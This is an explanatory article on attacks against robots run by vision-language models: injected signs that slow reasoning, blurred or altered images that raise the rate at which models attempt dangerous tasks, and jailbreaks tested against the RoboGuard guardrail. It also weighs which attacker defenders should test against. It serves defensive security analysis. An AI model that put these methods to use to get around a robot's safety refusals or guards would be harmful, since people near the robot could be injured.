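An attacker can cause some of the slowdown without searching for an optimized sign. Qiang Han and colleagues tried several signs on the same 100 pictures per model. Random text had almost no effect, but a plain request for careful reasoning made Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL take about a third longer and Gemma3 take 3.5 times as long. One of the optimized signs made Kimi-VL take 4.5 times as long, Qwen3-VL 3.5 times and Gemma3 16.75 times. These figures are much higher than those for the 3,000 pictures, perhaps because they compare average times, which a few extremely long replies can raise.

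In one example, the model took 8 seconds to reply with random text in view and 48 seconds with the optimized sign. A model that normally needs 8 seconds is too slow for emergency braking, so the attack is a greater threat to decisions that can wait, such as how to get around a blocked aisle. Developers can also limit how long the model may write, which Help Net Security says requires almost no resources. The robot then needs a backup behavior for when time runs out. If that behavior is to stand still, an attacker who wanted to stop the robot has succeeded anyway.

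### Blurred and altered pictures

An attacker can also change the picture after the camera takes it. RoboCurve, a public benefit corporation that tests robot models, gave five advanced models dangerous tasks in 900 trials. The models attempted the task in 27% of trials with the original images, about 88% with blurred images and 97% with altered ones. After correcting for the 27% of trials in which the models attempted the task with the original images, the rates are 84% for blurred images and 96% for altered ones.

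Blurring accounted for most of the increase, and it requires no knowledge of the model. Blurring may work because a model has to recognize a danger before it can refuse, so it is less likely to refuse when a warning label is too blurred to read.

The 27% may not apply to other tasks or models. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports on RoboHarm, an earlier RoboCurve test that simply asked models to do dangerous things with a pair of robot arms. On four of the five tasks, including putting a screwdriver into a toaster, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made 158 attempts in 160 trials, so altering the images could hardly have raised the rate. On the other task, stabbing a baby doll, Fable refused all 20 times and Astra never refused on safety grounds, so altered images could have raised Fable's attempt rate far more than Astra's.

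An attempt isn't a completed task either. In RoboHarm, Fable completed 34 of the 80 tasks it attempted, and Astra 60 of 97.

Who could alter a robot's images depends on how the images reach the model. In RoboHarm, the two language models received camera images and moved the arms through tool calls. On a robot built this way, anyone who controls the software between the camera and the model could change every picture. That could be the owner, the installer, a software supplier or an intruder on the network. A passer-by couldn't do this, but might be able to smear grease on the lens. It's unclear whether a smear would have the same effect as RoboCurve's blurring.

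Someone also has to request the dangerous task. The person most likely to control both the images and the instructions is the robot's own user, trying to get around a refusal. That makes this attack more like a jailbreak than an attack by a stranger who leaves a sign. An outsider who controlled only the images would have to wait for an instruction that the altered image made dangerous, such as a request to pour from a bottle whose label the attacker had hidden.

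### Knowledge and reach

These attacks show the difference between an attacker's knowledge and reach, which the white-box, gray-box and black-box labels tend to conflate. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the robot, its model and its task. Reach is where the attacker can act, such as in front of the camera, on the lens, on the link to the model or through the user's instructions.

| Attack | Knowledge used | Search | Reach needed |
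|---|---|---|---|
| Notes by the baskets | The task | None described | A spot in view |
| CHAI | The task and system prompt | Queries to the victim | A spot in view, such as a roof |
| Overthinking signs | The general kind of task | About 18,000 replies from a surrogate, most cut short | A spot in view |
| Blurred images | None | None | The lens or image link, and the instructions |

Anyone who could put an official-looking notice on the table by the baskets had a good chance of success against GPT-4o and Gemini, so physical access was the attacker's main limit. The same access achieved little against Qwen, where the attacker would have needed a better note, and perhaps queries to the model to find one.

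CHAI's limits varied by task. In the landing task, the attacker had to control the dangerous roof and needed feedback from the model, because SceneTAP's signs rarely worked without it. In the tracking task, signs worked well even in plain colors, but the attacker had to know which car the police were looking for, a detail of the operation that isn't in the model's weights.

To use the overthinking signs, an attacker needed only somewhere to put a sheet of paper, so the main limit was not knowing how the victim model would respond. For the blurred images, the only difficulty was getting access to the camera images to alter them.

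Attacking with a written note is also cheap, because the attacker doesn't have to buy weights or pay for queries. At the $50 per placement used in the earlier cost example, official-sounding notices would cost about $70 per successful attempt on a robot running GPT-4o and about $470 on one running Qwen, if the success rates from the photographs held in practice.

The attacker gives up some secrecy, because people can read the sign too. Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also change DriveLM's decision. Bystanders who don't know the language might leave such a sign in place. The findings come from single examples, so they don't show how often a translated sign works.

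## Which attacker a defender should test against

A written notice costs almost nothing to try, while a patch computed from stolen weights could cost tens of thousands of dollars. A robot company can't test every attack, so it has to decide how much the attacker in its tests should know. Researchers disagree. Some would assume an attacker who knows the whole defense, others would copy what real attackers do, and the ranking by Huang and colleagues suggests starting with an attacker who has partial knowledge.

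### Assuming the attacker knows the defense

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon, an American mathematician, later summarized the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

The argument's first premise is that secrets leak, because staff change jobs and anyone can buy a robot and take it apart. The second is that one leak defeats a secrecy-based defense on every robot that uses it. If 1,000 robots rely on a hidden filter that removes adversarial patches, one leaked description of the filter exposes all 1,000.

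Ciphers avoid this problem because the owner can quickly replace a leaked key. A VLA has no good equivalent of a key. A company can keep the model's weights secret, but replacing them means retraining the model, and a whole fleet may share the same weights.

New random numbers drawn for each image are more like a cipher's key. Athalye and colleagues allow for this by assuming a white-box attacker who knows the model and the defense but not the random values in use. One defense they tested enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a blank frame. In its designers' strongest test, the classifier still got 32.8% of attacked images right, and the designers considered an attack on the full range of sizes and positions computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack and reduced the figure to zero. The random values did not protect the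 classifier the way a key protects a good cipher, because a single altered image could fool it at almost any size and position the defense chose.

Testing with an informed attacker can also change which design a developer should choose. Another defense rewrote each color value as a row of ones and zeros, and its designers also trained the classifier on attacked images. In their test, the classifier got 80% of attacked images right. Against an attack designed for the encoding, it got 30% right, while a classifier trained on attacked images without the encoding got 47% right, so adding the encoding made the model easier to attack.

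Athalye and colleagues think an attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to send it queries. This minimum doesn't include the weights, so the attacker is gray-box under the definitions used here. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defense is no stronger if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

The best argument for white-box testing is practical, since a company already has the weights it needs to run the test. A robot that could withstand a white-box attacker would also withstand less-informed attackers with the same goal and reach, but failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

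### Copying what attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers choose the cheapest method that achieves their goal, and that cheap methods rarely need gradients. A defender with a limited budget should therefore deal with the most likely threats first.

They searched a public database of AI incidents to see what attackers do, and found none that involved gradients. They then examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently. There were about 9,000 such pages in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against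 software that detects network intrusions.

Apruzzese and colleagues also think that researchers do a poor job of measuring the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners submitted last, so an attacker in a hurry might prefer the method that uses more queries. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defenses in machine learning at leading security conferences. Only three included a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

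Testing only the model can miss the most likely weaknesses. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) found this when they attacked deployed systems with millions of users. Many of the flaws came from ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Even with full knowledge of the software and the weights, the attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, so a system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs could block even some well-informed attackers.

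Protection against unlikely attacks also has a price, because models trained to resist attacks usually make more mistakes on normal inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when that price is worth paying. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of decisions under attack. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth having when

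p × A > z

With 95% accuracy and 1% of decisions under attack, a robust model is worthwhile for the company only if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This ignores the extra cost of training the robust model, which makes it less attractive.

For robots, the assumption of equal costs is doubtful, since a mistake chosen by an attacker could injure someone. If it costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

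kpA / (1 − p + kp) > z

If a mistake caused by an attacker is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, but only one decision in a million is under attack, the company can accept a loss of up to about 0.1 points. If it is 100 times as harmful and 1% of decisions are under attack, the company can accept a loss of up to 48 points. The formula is only as useful as the estimates of k and p, and for robots both would be largely guesswork.

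### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what an outsider could do to their systems. Only 4.1% reported enough access for a white-box attack on the model's inputs, while 34.6% reported enough for a black-box one. They also reported how many queries their systems allowed:

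| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

DURA's black-box version used 204,800 queries, which at most 17% of these systems would allow. Up to 44% might allow RoboPAIR's ten rounds. Most published black-box attacks on image classifiers need query counts in the middle of the table, where there are few systems.

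These figures describe AI systems in general, many of which may have little in common with robots. They also cover only the access that respondents knew about. If a robot runs an unmodified copy of OpenVLA, an attacker can download the model's full weights, regardless of how much access the average company allows.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024) reports that some practitioners thought attacks on inputs were irrelevant to them, and one reason they gave was that they control access to the data. A company whose robot works around people has less control, because anyone in the room can put a sign in front of the camera.

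The main weakness of copying past attackers is that their record may not predict future attacks. Few robots have been running these models for long, and an attacker who currently succeeds with a written notice has no reason to compute anything. Once a company blocks notices, that attacker may try something else. The record may also be incomplete, since investigators would struggle to show that someone used gradients to make a particular image. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the claim in their title and call for better forensic methods.

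### Starting with partial knowledge

The case for testing against gray-box attackers first depends on partial knowledge being both common and dangerous. In the survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune third-party models, while only 7.7% said their own model was public. An attacker who knows the ancestor model but not the final weights may therefore be fairly typical, though the survey doesn't show how many of those ancestor models are public or easy to identify.

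The danger of partial knowledge depends on what the attacker knows. Against OpenVLA, for example, having the victim's own encoder helped the attacker far more than knowing its ancestor.

The instruction "test a gray-box attacker" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the attacker knows. Suppose an attacker could learn five things separately: the encoder, the ancestor model, the system prompt, the list of functions and the safety rules. There are 30 ways to know some of them but not all. A sensible tester would start with whatever is easiest to find out and add one item at a time.

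Adding items this way shows the company how much each secret helps an attacker. A white-box test can find a flaw without showing which information an attacker needs to exploit it, and incident records show only what past attackers used. Suppose an attack's success rate rose from 10% to 60% once the attacker had the system prompt. The company would then have good reason to remove the prompt from the robot's phone app, and even better reason to fix the flaw, since the prompt may leak anyway.

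Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Kerckhoffs's argument doesn't rule out such defenses, but it means a company that uses them needs a plan for when the secret leaks.

### Two flaws, three measures

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a test. Testing against an attacker with full knowledge helps a company estimate the most damage an attack could do. Evidence about real attackers helps it estimate the damage to expect in a typical year. Gradually increasing what the test attacker knows helps it find the attack that works with the least knowledge.

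Suppose a company runs 1,000 warehouse robots and its testers find two ways to stop them. One is a patch, computed from the company's private model weights, that an attacker could print on boxes that pass through every site. The other is a written notice that stops one robot until someone removes the notice. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Patch on boxes | Written notice |
|---|---|---|
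| Knowledge needed | Private weights | None |
| Cost per attempt | $25,000 | $50 |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Damage if it succeeds | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Attempts per year | 0.01 | 20 |
| Expected damage per year | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Attacker's cost per success | $31,250 | $100 |

The patch could do 1,000 times as much damage as the notice in the worst case, but the notice is more than 300 times cheaper for an attacker who just wants to stop a robot. The notice has slightly higher expected damage, but this depends on a guess that someone will attempt the patch attack once a century. At one attempt every 50 years, the patch's expected damage doubles to $16,000 and exceeds the notice's. The two flaws have equal expected damage at one attempt every 80 years, and no company could estimate the frequency of such a rare event that precisely.

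Now suppose the company stops the notice from working. An attacker who could identify the ancestor model might then compute a patch from it. If placing the patch cost $50 and it worked 31% of the time, as such a patch did on OpenVLA in simulation, stopping a robot would cost about $160, only about 60% more than before the fix. Testers who knew of only the first two flaws might conclude that the cost had risen to about $31,000.

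This is the strongest reason to test against attackers with partial knowledge, because it shows how much a company gains by blocking the easiest attack. The easiest attack may still need no knowledge of the system, so starting with gray-box attacks would be a mistake if the robot obeys any official-looking notice.

### How RoboGuard works

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks an LLM planner's plans before the robot carries them out. Several of the researchers also worked on RoboPAIR, which the team uses to attack RoboGuard.

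The developer first gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's functions and a few general rules, such as not harming anyone. It then works in three steps:

1. A second language model reads the rules and the robot's current map, which lists the places and objects it has found.
2. This model turns the rules into exact constraints for that map, such as never going to a particular area. It writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, eventually or never.
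3. Conventional software checks the planner's actions one by one against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the software replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

The second model never sees the user's messages, so a jailbreak addressed to the planner doesn't reach it. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, because the protection comes from separating the two models, not from hiding the rules.

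The third step comes with a mathematical proof that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but the proof doesn't cover whether the constraints are the right ones. In the tests, unsafe plans got through when the second model missed something, such as the fact that a hammer can be a weapon.

### RoboGuard against better-informed attackers

The simulated tests used ten wordings of each of seven harmful requests in three kinds of environment, for a total of 210 attempts per attack. RoboGuard reduced the rate at which RoboPAIR got the robot to accept an unsafe plan from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks.

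The 2.3% figure is for jailbreaks prepared on the unguarded robot. Ravichandran and colleagues then ran RoboPAIR directly against the guarded robot and gave the attacker different amounts of information:

| Information about the guard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None, attack prepared on the unguarded robot | 2.3% |
| Whether it blocked each plan | 2.5% |
| Its decisions and its map | 2.9% |
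| Its decisions, rules, constraints and reasoning | 3.8% |
| All of these | 5.2% |

This is close to the comparison missing from the original RoboPAIR study, because only the attacker's knowledge changes. The attacker who saw everything succeeded about twice as often as the one who saw only the guard's decisions. If each rate comes from 210 attempts, that is about 11 successes compared with 5, a difference that could be chance, although the rate did rise with each addition to the attacker's knowledge. RoboGuard blocked most attacks even when the attacker could see how it worked.

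Letting the second model reason step by step seems to have mattered more than how much the attacker knew. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning this way, RoboPAIR's success rate in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

They call the best-informed attacker white-box, but it is gray-box under the definitions used here. It saw the guard's map, rules and reasoning, but not the weights of GPT-4o, the model behind both the planner and the guard. It therefore could not compute gradients, so the 5.2% figure is weak evidence of what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

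The attacker's search was also short, with 15 language-model queries per adaptive attack, far fewer than the thousands of attempts that Athalye and colleagues consider a reasonable minimum. If an attacker could run the whole attack 20 times with the same independent chance each time, a 2.5% success rate would rise to about 40% and a 5.2% rate to about 66%. The true figures would probably be lower, because some requests may never work. But a low success rate offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying, so RoboGuard would benefit from the kind of lockout that Evtimov and colleagues recommend.

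The largest gap in the tests is attacks on the map, which RoboGuard relies on. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures. In one of their trials on a real robot, RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore until it found a person, then added a constraint to keep the robot away. An attacker who hid that person from the robot's vision system might prevent RoboGuard from adding the constraint, even without knowing that the guard existed. ADVEDM hid objects from planners, though its attacker needed the vision encoder and access to the camera data.

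On a real Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. Here too, the attacker prepared the attacks without access to the guard. Zero successes in 35 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, so the result doesn't show that the guard works better on a real robot than in simulation.

To estimate the most damage an attack could do, a company would need to repeat the tests with many more queries and a corrupted map. A company that expects only copied jailbreaks could reasonably use the 2.3% figure. To find the easiest attack, testers should probably try to fool the camera first and leave the guard's reasoning for later.

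### What the EU AI Act specifies

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers the security of AI systems, names some types of attack. According to Grosse and colleagues, these include poisoning, which tampers with training data, and evasion, which alters the inputs to a trained model. The article calls for measures against them "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this qualification crucial because systems differ so much in what outsiders can reach.

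Evasion can be white-box, gray-box or black-box, so naming evasion doesn't specify how much the attacker in a test should know. A patch computed from a robot's weights and one computed from its ancestor model both count as evasion. A company could cite the words "where appropriate" to justify testing only the attacks it considers likely, but a regulator could equally cite them to justify expecting a white-box test of a robot whose weights are public.

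Grosse and colleagues argue that regulation is needed because companies don't seem to restrict access for security reasons. In their survey, people who knew more about AI security were not significantly more likely to limit outsiders' access. This is weak evidence because they tested 56 relationships and used a strict threshold to avoid false positives, which could have hidden a modest effect.
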